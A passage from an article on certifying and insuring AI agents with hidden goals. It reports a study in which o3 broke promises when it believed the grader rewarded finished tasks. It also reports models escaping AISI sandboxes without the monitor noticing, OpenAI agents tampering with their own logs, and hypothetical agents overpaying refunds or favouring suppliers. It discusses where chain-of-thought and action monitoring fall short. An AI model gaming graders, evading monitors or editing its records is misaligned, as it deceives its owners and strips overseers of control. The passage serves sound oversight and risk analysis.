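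To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between completing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

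| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished tasks | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted would score well. These rates don't apply to commercial models, which do get safety training, but the pattern is a problem for certifiers because a certification test also grades the model. A reward-seeking refund agent could follow the returns policy carefully in AIUC's tests. Once deployed, it might infer that its score depends on how many conversations it resolves, and grant refunds to end them.

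Højmark and colleagues had OpenAI's cooperation and could retrain the models. A certifier with only an ordinary account could instead state a grader's preferences in the prompt, but some models identified this as a trap and chose the answer they predicted the researchers wanted. Outsiders can run the full experiment on models whose weights are public, as Højmark and colleagues did with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They found that training it to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. A certifier could run a similar check on an agent built on an open model, though AIUC-1 doesn't appear to require it.

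### Action records or stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text, the chain of thought, sometimes reveals a motive. The Financial Stability Board suggested in a 2026 consultation that financial institutions log it in some cases. In its reply, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company advised them to rely on "auditable execution records" instead. These would include:

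- what the agent received, retrieved and produced
- each tool call, with its details and result
- the identity and permissions the agent used
- human approvals and overrides
- the consequences of each action

AIUC's main objection to logging a model's written reasoning is that the reasoning may not match the steps the model actually took, so the log can give false assurance. It adds that storing the text creates risks for privacy, security, trade secrets and legal privilege. AIUC would still allow summaries of the reasoning, as long as readers treat them as unverified explanations.

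Good evidence supports the main reason. Mythos 5 justified its attacks with invalid arguments, and in an Anthropic test, a monitor caught far more of the model's misconduct when researchers hid the model's reasoning from the monitor. Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than before. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any steps, even when the problems would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

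But records of actions have weaknesses too. AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without an alarm in 45 per cent of its real attempts, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

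An agent might also interfere with the records. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so a company that had kept only the action records would have lacked some of the best evidence. AIUC's approach therefore needs a log that the agent cannot edit.

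AIUC is right that harmless-looking reasoning proves little. An incriminating passage is much stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason for a model to describe a plan to cheat its owner if it doesn't have one. It makes sense to keep the reasoning text where privacy allows, use it to find leads, and check every lead against what the agent did. AIUC's point about legal privilege deserves some suspicion, because similar worries led lawyers to discourage the records from which cyber insurers could have learned which safeguards worked.

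The purchasing agent's action records may be more useful than its reasoning. If they include every offer the agent retrieved, an auditor could see that it rejected cheaper parts 500 times, whatever explanation it gave. But if the agent never asked rival suppliers for prices, the records would contain no rival offers to compare.

Interpretability tools might avoid both problems by examining the activity inside a model as it works. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is focusing more on this kind of monitoring because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch less in future. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team considers them too unreliable to be a primary defence.

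Other results support that caution. Two of the five interpretability tools in AuditBench helped little on any type of model, and a third, which steers the model towards honesty, made the investigator do worse. In the sandbagging audit, detectors of internal deception raised false alarms over harmless behaviour. Insurers would also need the developer's help to use these tools on a closed model.

### Assessors inside the AI companies

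Some outside assessors now get that help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has worked with Anthropic under two very different sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company.

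| | Earlier METR review | METR at Anthropic, new terms | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One internal report | Similar to an employee's, for six people | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Company's control over publication | Veto and redaction | Narrow redactions, no veto | Redaction of confidential information; may request delays |

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, describe what an embedded assessor might do. They propose testing specific claims by the developer, for instance that monitors cover every internal use of its agents, that the monitors would notice an agent that had gone rogue, and that the monitors themselves are trustworthy. Staff who can see the monitors' settings and past alerts are much better placed to judge such claims than a certifier who sends prompts from outside.

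AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers, has proposed a scale for comparing such assessments. Its *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines four assurance levels, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An underwriter could use the scale to ask for a minimum level of audit.

No insurer appears to have said publicly that it uses these assessors' findings to set a price or refuse a policy. Staff from AVERI, Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote Trout and colleagues' report with employees of two insurers, and the report advises underwriters to use a policyholder's audit report where one exists. But the policyholder is usually a retailer or an agent vendor, while METR examines the company that made the model.

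The findings would probably be most useful for estimating accumulation risk, since a hidden goal in a widely used model could affect every agent built on it. An insurer with 1,000 clients on one model might lower its limits after a bad report, or ask some clients to switch models. It would first have to use the findings to estimate losses in money. The embedded assessors mostly study how a developer's own agents behave inside the company. An insurer can't easily infer from this how often the same model would overpay refunds for a shop that gives it different tools and instructions. The findings may also describe a model that the vendor has already replaced.

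### When an insurer can ignore motives

An underwriter might argue that insurers don't need to know an agent's motives. Motor insurers price large groups of drivers from past claims without knowing why each driver crashes. An insurer could price agents the same way, treating hidden goals as one more cause of claims, if losses are frequent enough to count and independent of one another, and if each agent's permissions cap what it can lose.

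Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers that use refund agents, and each retailer's payment software caps refunds at $5,000 a day. Each retailer compares refunds with returned goods every week, so an agent can lose at most $35,000 before the retailer notices. If each retailer independently has a 2 per cent chance of such a loss each year, the insurer can expect 20 claims a year totalling $700,000, or $700 per client. In most years it would receive between 11 and 29 claims. The insurer could estimate the claim rate from a few years of claims without knowing whether the agents were confused, manipulated or scheming.

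This reply is sound for the refund agent as described, but it relies on the retailer noticing the loss. If a purchasing agent secretly overpays a supplier it favours, the buyer may never notice and so never make a claim. The insurer would then record no loss, and might even give the buyer a discount at renewal. The agent's motives therefore matter to the buyer in this case, even though the insurer can safely ignore them.

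Independence is harder to guarantee, because copies of one model may share a hidden goal and act on it under the same conditions. A new version of the model or a change in how companies monitor it could set off all of them at once. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which pleases its graders only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once they can no longer affect that aim. Years of good claims data would then give no warning. What the insurer can still calculate is the worst case:

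Largest joint loss = clients × daily cap × days until discovery

With weekly checks, that comes to 1,000 × $5,000 × 7, or $35 million, 50 times the expected annual claims. If the retailers took 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, the total would be $360 million. The insurer can reduce this figure by requiring lower caps and more frequent checks, even if it knows nothing about the model's goals.

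The caps must be in software that the agent cannot change, since an agent can ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions. AISI's sandbox results give some support for strict limits, because they show that a barrier that is harder to get around makes an attempt easier to detect as well as less likely to succeed. Mythos 5.2 often escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed, but the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complex steps.

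Strict caps suit refunds because most refunds are small. A company that wants an agent to negotiate $5 million supply contracts can't limit it to $5,000 a day. The company will sign too few contracts to produce useful claims data, and one bad contract could exceed the policy's limit. The company could have an employee approve every contract, but the employee would need to compare the rival offers independently, since the agent might have chosen which ones to show.
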